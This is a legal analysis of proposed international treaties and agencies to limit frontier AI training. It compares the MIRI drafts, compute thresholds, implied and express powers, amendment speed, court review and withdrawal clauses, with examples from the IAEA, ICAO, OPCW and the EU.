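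Members must move every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. They must update a register of these chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Chip factories that the ISIA cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Inside data centres, the agency can slow the connections between chips so that the chips can run existing models but not train new ones. If the agency cannot verify what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

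A division of the Secretariat also decides which kinds of AI research the members must monitor and which they must ban. To check that the bans are followed, it may interview researchers, place auditors in organisations and track the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who used to do restricted work.

A majority of the Executive Council must approve a challenge inspection, and the state to be inspected must then admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The agency can carry out up to twenty a year in any one country. The inspected state must approve the members of the team, which could cause delay, although the agency is supposed to agree on lists of inspectors in advance. Members accept these terms when they join, so the ISIA, unlike the IAEA, would not need a separate agreement with each state.

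When the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require a state to give up hardware and call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which can go as far as cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres. Members would carry these out themselves and would not need the Council's permission. The Council reviews whether each action is necessary and proportionate, but the draft does not require the review to take place before the action.

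### How the agency's remit can grow

The drafters expected fixed limits to go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in four years, which sixteen H100s could perform in nine days. The ban on research into better algorithms should slow this decline, but the agency would probably still have to lower its limits from time to time.

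Under Article III, if "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that members must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by a majority of those voting. An outvoted state cannot keep its own rule, whereas under ICAO it could do so by filing a difference.

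The thirty-day limit is sensible, but the Director-General could get around it by issuing the same change again on the thirty-first day, which the text does not forbid. An order to pause a "class" of training runs has no time limit. A Director-General who lost the vote on a lower threshold might therefore pause every run above that threshold instead, if monitoring had found something worrisome. The Council's most reliable response would be to dismiss the Director-General, which takes a two-thirds majority.

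The definitions in Article II give the agency more discretion. "Dangerous AI activities" are those that substantially increase the risk of superintelligence, and "the activities of the ISIA" may modify what the term covers. Credible information about such activities is enough to justify a challenge inspection, so the agency would expand its power to inspect by widening the definition. A member could object that Article XIV requires an Executive Council vote to change a definition, but the agency could reply that Article II has no such condition.

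An emergency change could also have drastic effects when combined with another sentence of Article II, which presumes that a project aims to build superintelligence if it breaks the limits on training and the ISIA has not "explicitly authorized" it. Suppose a company is halfway through a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which it was free to start because the agency did not respond for thirty days. The Director-General then lowers the upper limit to 10²³ FLOP. The run is now too large, and the agency's silence does not count as explicit authorisation, so other states may presume that the company is building superintelligence. Article XII would let them act against it, with force as a last resort. They would have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, which would be difficult if the company had agreed to stop. Even so, the drafters could easily have avoided the problem by giving existing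 runs a few days to shut down.

The main limit on the growth of the Executive Council's powers is the draft's distinction between definitions and purposes. The Council can change "specific definitions and implementation methods" by majority vote, but a fundamental change to an article's purpose is an amendment, which any member can block. The draft does not specify who decides whether a proposal is an amendment. It gives courts no role and sends disputes about the treaty to the Council, which would in effect rule on the extent of its own powers. A majority could also weaken the treaty, for example by raising the upper limit a hundredfold, and a state that had joined for the sake of the ban could only argue that this needed an amendment.

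Such a dispute is likely to concern the running of finished models. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can substantially automate AI research, limits on training will not be enough, because the models could find better algorithms themselves. The ISIA draft has no separate rules on what existing models may do, but the agency would still have a good argument for stopping a model that was doing banned research. Members accept checks on "total chip usage", and a company that has its model do the research is arguably doing it too. This argument would hardly apply to a model that only helped criminals steal passwords, because the treaty is about superintelligence rather than crime.

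### A coalition of two in place of an agency

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the version by Scher and colleagues, which keeps most of the ISIA draft's wording but removes the ISIA itself. Instead, the members "constitute the coalition", which has an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body that coordinates the work. There is no conference in which every member votes. The two Council members decide by consensus, and either can veto the technical body's decisions.

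The team gives three reasons for this design. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement could work without both. The agreement can also adapt faster if fewer states must approve a change. Finally, giving an international body an intelligence service good enough to satisfy both governments would be unprecedented, so each would check on the other itself, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals who face a common threat, and finds the usual comparison with non-proliferation agreements inadequate.

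The change makes some powers stronger and others weaker. A training run in the monitored range now needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site, so silence no longer counts as approval. But a challenge inspection needs consensus in the Council, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Similarly, Chinese inspectors could refuse to let an American run begin, but once they had signed, the United States could veto any later order to pause it. The text relies on each side's spies to make up for these vetoes, and requires the technical body to give both governments all the information it has.

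Other members have very little say, because the two Council members can amend the agreement by consensus and the amendment binds everyone. According to the team's commentary, revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires only the agreement of those two. A third state that joins therefore accepts in advance any amendment the United States and China later agree on. It could seldom argue that the coalition had acted ultra vires, because the Council could amend the agreement to supply the missing power. It could leave on twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

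The new version also has no clause on legal personality. The coalition has less need of such a clause than the ISIA would, since national officials do most of the inspecting and answer to their own governments. But without the clause, the coalition would also have more trouble establishing legal personality, because a council of two states with vetoes hardly has a will distinct from that of its members.

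This could cause trouble for inspections in Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, but Taiwan could probably not join a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, in which it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the Agency and the United States. That works because the IAEA can be a party to an agreement in its own name. The coalition probably could not, so the United States might have to sign alone, and China might not accept inspections of the world's most important chip factories on those terms.

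The later draft also replaces many uses of "shall" with the present tense, so that a member "does not develop" superintelligence where the earlier draft had "shall not". A government that wanted to evade the agreement might argue that this wording states a policy rather than a duty. The argument is weak, because other clauses still use "shall" and the agreement sets penalties, but it would be easy to rule out.

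MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the two-country structure and describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China.

### Other proposals since 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP two years before the ISIA draft, and required states to regulate everything above 10²¹. The treaty does not create an agency, but members promise to negotiate one in good faith, which obliges them to try but not to succeed. The future agency would adjust both thresholds and do research on very powerful AI. The ban could end once the agency had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely. The agency would therefore be judging its own readiness, and its researchers might be eager to start. Members would meet every year in Geneva to review the upper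 limit, but the treaty does not settle who prevails if they and the agency disagree.

The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Scholefield and colleagues attribute to a researcher named Bilge, includes a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. Only this laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The laboratory would have to buy chips, employ scientists and own what they make, so it would need domestic legal capacity from its first day, at least in the country where it operated. It would also hold the world's most dangerous models, so clear rules on immunity and compensation would be more urgent than for an inspectorate.

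Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP for their certification scheme. A body that certifies national regulators does not need most of the ISIA's powers, because other countries impose the penalty by restricting trade. It could also widen its influence without new powers by making its certificate harder to get. Its treaty would therefore need to specify who sets the standard and how much notice countries get before it changes.

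Belfield puts his proposed limits on chip imports in a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. The treaty founding his agency could then stay short, and a state that disliked the trade restrictions could still join.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause AI development if the risks were unacceptable. The existing network is not a legal person. Unless the treaty gave its network legal personality, each order to pause would presumably have to come from an institute acting under its own country's law, and a government that disliked the order could change that law.

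The table compares the three texts that have the most detailed provisions on thresholds and who may change them.

| Text | Legal personality | Main express powers | Power to widen the remit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft | No clause | Review and pause training, monitor chips, classify research, make challenge inspections | Director-General for thirty days, then a majority of the Executive Council | Executive Council, and a conference of members every three years |
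| Scher and colleagues | No clause | Much the same, plus limits on yearly chip production | Director-General for thirty days, then the United States and China, which can also amend the agreement | The same two states, and a conference every three years |
| Miotti | Left to later negotiation | Verify compliance and research powerful AI, once the agency exists | The future agency adjusts both thresholds | Conference of members every year |

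### The concentration of power

An agency that can switch off data centres and keep track of scientists could be abused. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse parts of their agreement. They argue that the present course is much worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and restrict the publication of nuclear research. They also say that narrow powers, transparency and control by several states would reduce the risk of abuse.

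The comparison with an unregulated race is fair, and someone who shares the team's view of superintelligence will find it decisive, but it justifies only having an agreement, not the particular powers in this one. Narrow powers are a weak safeguard when two governments can widen them without asking anyone else, and control by several states adds little protection when there are only two. The ISIA draft spreads power among more states but also has no court. A halt to AI training doesn't require these omissions, since a panel of judges could hear complaints about pause orders much as the Seabed Disputes Chamber hears those of mining contractors.

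### Political feasibility

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They thought that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. Other writers find resistance to much milder measures. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, observes that governments outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about building AI agents that refuse to break treaties, says that one of the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI is monitoring that states may find unpalatable.

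MIRI's main answer is that many policies lack support until opinion suddenly changes, which could happen because of a near miss, a surge of public concern or better-informed politicians. Scher and colleagues add that governments do not accept a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in any other field. That should persuade anyone who believes the figure, but a government that believes it may still refuse to stop if it expects its rival to cheat, which is why so much of the text is about verification.

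They also propose reaching the agreement in stages. The two governments would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. Next they would set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year and warn each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after these steps. The early stages need no international organisation, so the governments could leave the questions of legal personality and powers until they had some experience of working together.

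The team acknowledges, though, that waiting has a drawback. As chips spread and algorithms improve, an agency that could have managed with a register of large data centres may later need to monitor small ones, and then what finished models do. Governments would therefore have to grant more powers the longer they wait, which could make agreement harder even as the danger becomes more obvious.

A further objection is that countries outside the agreement could continue developing AI. MIRI replies that the agreement can work without worldwide membership, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter outsiders. This is plausible for a coalition led by the United States and China, but much less so for thirty middle-sized countries acting without them.

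A critic pointed out to Amadori, who helped write a proposal for middle powers to act together, that the United States could pressure members one at a time until some left. Amadori called this a good point and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Such penalties would have to be in the founding treaty, because an agency could hardly claim an implied power to punish a state for withdrawing, especially if the treaty gave members a right to withdraw.

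## Ways to write an AI agency's powers, tested on the same disputes

The draft treaties differ in so many respects that their powers clauses are hard to compare, so this section gives the thirty-member AI agency one treaty and changes only that clause. The treaty's purpose is to reduce serious harm from AI. Members must report every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP and admit the agency's inspectors to it. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models with "systemic risk". The treaty gives the agency international legal personality but does not mention headquarters agreements, publicity, pauses or model weights.

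### Four clauses and a variant

| Clause | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Purposes | "The Agency shall work to reduce serious harm from AI. It may inspect training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP." |
| Incidental powers | "The Agency has the powers on this list, and any incidental power that is implicit in a listed power and necessary for using it." |
| Closed list | "The Agency has only the powers on this list. Nobody may imply others, except for its internal administration." |
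| Annex | The incidental powers clause, plus: "Annex A sets the threshold and technical definitions. Members may change it by a two-thirds vote, with effect after 60 days." |
| Flexibility | The closed list, plus: "If the Agency needs a further power to achieve its purpose, the members may grant it by unanimous vote." |

In each version, the only listed power is to inspect runs above the threshold.

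The purposes clause lets whoever interprets the treaty decide which powers are implied, as most older treaties do. This need not favour the agency. An article on the *teleological turn in the law of international organisations* explores how lawyers use an organisation's purposes to regulate as well as empower it, and in 1996 the International Court relied on the WHO's purposes in ruling against it.

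The incidental powers clause follows the seabed convention. The closed list nearly matches the strictest reading of conferral, but it still lets the agency hire staff or set up a tribunal for them. Gadkowski (2022), in *Limitations to the Implied Powers of International Organizations*, also finds more room for implied powers inside an organisation than in its dealings with states. The annex clause resembles ICAO's procedure for adopting standards, but gives states no right to opt out.

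The flexibility clause is a simplified version of Article 352 in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016). Article 352 applies when the EU's treaties set an objective but do not provide the power to achieve it. The European Commission must propose a measure, every government in the Council of ministers must agree, and the European Parliament must consent. The Commission must also alert national parliaments. Governments cannot use the article for foreign and security policy, or to harmonise national laws where the treaties rule that out.

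In 1979 governments used an earlier version of Article 352 to protect wild birds, although the treaty did not yet mention the environment. Konstadinides (2012) examines the controversy over how the EU's competence has grown beyond the powers conferred on it. A declaration attached to the treaties now confirms that Article 352 cannot extend the EU's powers beyond the treaties' general framework. Gadkowski explains that governments may use it to fill a gap but not to make what would in effect be a treaty amendment.

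Implied powers work differently from Article 352, although EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes the article as the basis for using them. In a 1971 case on road transport, the European Court of Justice found that the EU could negotiate international agreements on subjects where it could make internal rules, and no government had to vote for that power. Article 352 always requires a unanimous vote, which can be slow. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that the country's minister may support such a measure only after parliament has approved it by law. If several members of an AI agency had similar rules, a unanimous vote could take almost as long as an amendment.

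### Results for five acts

| Act | Purposes | Incidental powers | Closed list | Annex | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a headquarters agreement | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably, and certainly after a unanimous vote |
| Inspect a capable model trained below the threshold | To check the size of the run, perhaps more | Only to check the size of the run | No | New runs, once members lower the threshold | Only after a unanimous vote |
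| Name the state behind a hidden run | Probably | Open to dispute | No | Open to dispute | Only if that state votes for it |
| Order a pause | A brief hold at most | A brief hold at most | No | A brief hold at most | If members grant the power in advance |
| Demand model weights from a company | No | No | No | No | Only if national law supports the demand |

The headquarters agreement is difficult only under the closed list. It covers the agency's offices, taxes and staff, which sounds like internal administration, but it is also a treaty with a state. A host government that regretted its promises could argue that the agency had no power to sign. That argument would probably fail, because the members can't have expected the agency to work without a headquarters. Adding headquarters agreements to the list would avoid the dispute.

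The model below the threshold is a harder case. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a better algorithm to match a model that took five times as much computing a year earlier. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects this kind of progress under any limit on computing, because data and algorithms will still improve.

Unless the list of powers is closed, inspectors should at least be able to check the size of a run, because the duty to admit them to large runs would mean little if each member alone decided which runs were large. A closed list rules out even this implied power, so a company could keep inspectors away by reporting a size below the threshold, such as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Drafters could easily miss this serious defect.

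Inspecting the model because it might be dangerous needs a stronger justification. Under the purposes clause, the agency could argue that the most worrying models now fall below the threshold and that it cannot do its job without inspecting them. Gadkowski reports some support for implying powers when an organisation has serious difficulty using its express ones. But he also quotes Judge Moreno Quintana, who wrote in 1962 that implied powers have no place where express powers cover the situation, and he adds that nobody can presume a power that limits state sovereignty. A member could reasonably say that by setting a threshold, the founders meant to leave smaller runs alone.

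With an annex, members could lower the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP and inspect the company's next run. They would still have trouble inspecting the model the company had already finished, because the listed power covers training runs. They might redefine "training run" in the annex to include tests of finished models, but the company's government could call that ultra vires, since the new definition would create a new power. Drafters who want inspectors to test finished models should put that power in the list and leave only the numbers to the annex.

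An agency can publicly name a state without that state's cooperation, and the OPCW has named attackers although its treaty does not expressly empower it to. The purposes clause should be enough to let the AI agency name states, because publicity is an obvious way to deter hidden runs. If the agency had only incidental powers, it would have to show that naming is implicit in its power to inspect and necessary for using that power. It could argue that a state which hides a run has prevented an inspection, and that publicity is the only pressure available. The state could reply that a confidential report to the members would be enough.

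That dispute depends on the word "necessary", which lawyers have never defined precisely. Gadkowski quotes the American chief justice John Marshall, who wrote that it "admits of all degrees of comparison", and the British lawyer Elihu Lauterpacht, who placed "essential" between important and indispensable. Engström (2012), in *Constructing the Powers of International Institutions*, questions whether a more constitutional vocabulary can overcome such disagreements and regards any account of an institution's powers as political. That seems right here, since a government accused of hiding a run will read "necessary" strictly and its rivals will read it loosely. But the wording still affects who has to make the harder argument.

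The closed list prevents the agency from publishing the name, but the agency could presumably still report to its own board as part of its internal administration. Any member could then name the state publicly. Whether the state was exposed would depend on whether another government wanted to embarrass it, and the public might have less reason to believe that government than a neutral agency.

An order to pause is harder to justify than a public accusation because it requires someone to obey. Inspectors may need a company to stop for a few hours so that nobody overwrites the logs, and the power to inspect arguably includes the power to order this. A pause until the model seems safe goes well beyond inspection, so the agency could only recommend one. According to Gadkowski, implied powers also cannot change how a treaty divides work among organs. If the treaty left violations to the governing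 board, the director could not use an implied power to stop a run without the board. Under the flexibility clause, members could agree on a power to pause before anyone knew which company it would affect, but once a run was under way, the company's government could vote no.

None of the clauses alone would get the agency the model weights, because the company is not a party to the treaty and even the inherent powers Seyersted defended would not extend to it. The members could unanimously create a legal basis for the demand, but in Britain, for example, the agency could not enforce the demand until Parliament had made that basis law, as the Tin Council's creditors found.

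The treaty could instead require each member to give a national institute access to the models its companies develop. With the fullest access, testers can study a model's weights and internal calculations, and retrain it. Scholefield and colleagues want public institutes to examine the inner workings of large models, but they cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run such tests only on models from its own jurisdiction. The institutes would therefore need to accept each other's results. The agency could then check the institutes' methods without holding any weights itself.

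### Slow amendments

The main argument for implied powers is that AI changes faster than treaties do. Governments signed the amendment adding Article 3 bis, the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft, on 10 May 1984. ICAO's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* shows that it took effect on 1 October 1998, more than 14 years later. In the meantime, an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people in 1988. Hardly any government had defended shooting at airliners, so the delay did not come from disagreement about the principle. The amendment now has 164 parties, but not the United States or India.

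The IAEA has waited even longer for an amendment that its members approved on 1 October 1999 to enlarge its Board from 35 seats to 43. Two-thirds of the members must accept it. In July 2019, the IAEA (2019) had 62 of the 114 acceptances it needed. By June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025), it had 68 of 120. Six more states had accepted, but membership growth had raised the target by six, so the amendment was still 52 short. Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* also lists Niger and Senegal as having accepted, but still not the United States, Russia, China or India.

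Urgency does not always bring a treaty amendment into force quickly. In 2005 governments agreed to extend the convention on protecting nuclear material to cover material used and stored inside countries, but the amendment did not take effect until May 2016. That February, the IAEA's director general was still calling it the "most important area of unfinished business in nuclear security," according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016).

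AI treaties could not wait that long. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of 27 in three years and almost five million in 14, though the trend is unlikely to last 14 years. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler, who think thresholds may need revising "every couple of months".

These delays are a good reason not to fix the threshold in the main text of a treaty. They are a weaker reason to rely on implied powers, because a company cannot learn the new threshold from them. Putting the threshold in an annex would address the problem more directly. After the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018, the OPCW's members voted in November 2019 to add Novichoks, the family of nerve agents involved, to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020,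 which is too slow by Heim and Koessler's standard but much faster than the three amendments.

An annex helps only with changes that its drafters foresaw. Adding a material to a list would not have extended the IAEA's authority to workshops that made centrifuge parts, and an AI agency may face a similar problem if, for example, dangerous models come from many small training runs on ordinary computers. Its members would then have to amend the treaty or use a flexibility clause, unless the agency relied on an implied power. An implied power might let the agency test a publicly available model or buy satellite images, but it would not let inspectors enter a building without permission.

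### The objection from rival states

A government deciding whether to join has to consider the powers the agency might gain later as well as those it starts with. If members or officials can expand those powers, the government may find that it has accepted inspections it would never have agreed to. The United States acted on a similar fear at the World Trade Organization. It complained for years that the organization's appeal judges were creating obligations members had never accepted, and it blocked new appointments. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear new appeals.

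Inspections are particularly sensitive because monitoring that reassures one state may reveal another's secrets, a trade-off between transparency and security that *Treaty-Following AI* describes. States would face this trade-off again with each new inspection power. But a closed list of powers is likely to leave more loopholes, which the article warns that states, or AI agents acting for them, may exploit. A state that favors a closed list to protect its own laboratories may therefore end up less safe overall, because its rivals could hide more.

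The objection is therefore strongest when a state cannot stop the agency's powers from growing. In an agency with thirty members, a two-thirds vote takes 20 members if everyone votes, so any 11 can block a change. That would not reassure a large country with few allies. The flexibility clause gives such a country a veto, which should make joining easier, but it gives the same veto to a state that is hiding a training run.

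Different kinds of powers could follow different rules. Members might change thresholds by a two-thirds vote but require unanimity for any change that lets officials enter a new kind of building, stop a training run or obtain a company's secrets. The agency could keep its incidental powers for administration, for checking the size of runs and for publishing its findings. This would not satisfy a government that objects to any outside scrutiny, but it would have little reason to join under any of the clauses.

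### Court review, voting rules, expiry and withdrawal

Judges could decide whether the agency had exceeded its powers, but Klabbers (2023), in *Of Cheques and Balances*, finds that few organisations have courts able to review their acts. He counts only the EU and the UN as having something close to a constitutional court. Immunity usually prevents national courts from reviewing these acts too. Founders who wanted judges to review an AI agency's acts would therefore have to create a court or give an existing one jurisdiction. A suspicious state might still doubt the value of judicial review, because the International Court of Justice's rulings have widened organisations' powers at least as often as they have limited them.

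A court would be more useful against the misuse of powers that the agency clearly has. Klabbers repeats a story, which he calls incredible, that the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization withheld food aid from Ethiopia for almost three weeks in 1984 because he disliked an Ethiopian diplomat. If the story is true, the cause was a personal grudge rather than a badly drafted list of powers. An AI agency's director could similarly delay approval of one country's training run and speed up another's, and none of the model clauses would prevent it.

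Supermajorities protect members only when a question reaches a vote. A director who relies on an implied power can act first and leave the members to organise a response. Klabbers calls control by members a "chimera" when they support what an organisation is doing or take little interest in it. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring a vote before the agency takes a new kind of action, such as naming a state for the first time. Klabbers also thinks that newer sources of money, including private companies, make organisations harder to control. Members could hardly restrain an AI agency by threatening to cut its budget if AI companies were ready to replace the money.

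An expiry date forces a vote on whether the agency should keep its powers. Finke proposes that an agreement limiting AI should end after five years. Meanwhile, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and the states would decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This leaves the final decision with the states rather than the organisation's officials, but a state that wanted the limits to end might reject every proposal and wait. Companies could also prepare for the end date by buying chips and planning large training runs.

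Expiry works better for a single power than for the whole treaty. A lower threshold could lapse after a year unless two-thirds of members renewed it, while the original threshold and the duty to admit inspectors stayed in force. Companies would have more certainty with a year than with the thirty days in the ISIA draft, and members could still correct a mistake without negotiating a new treaty.

A state that loses every vote can still leave if the treaty lets it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no withdrawal clause normally does not allow withdrawal, unless the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke recommends allowing states to leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He reasons that an outside state might suddenly start to catch up, and that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so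 far took about four months. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

Four months' notice is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice. Even a four-month notice period would not fully protect a state from a change it disliked. Under the model annex clause, a lower threshold takes effect after 60 days, so a state that gave notice on the day of the vote would have to obey the new threshold for about two months. The treaty could exempt a departing state from the change during its notice period. That would make joining less risky, but a company in that state could use the time to finish a training run that the new threshold was meant to cover.
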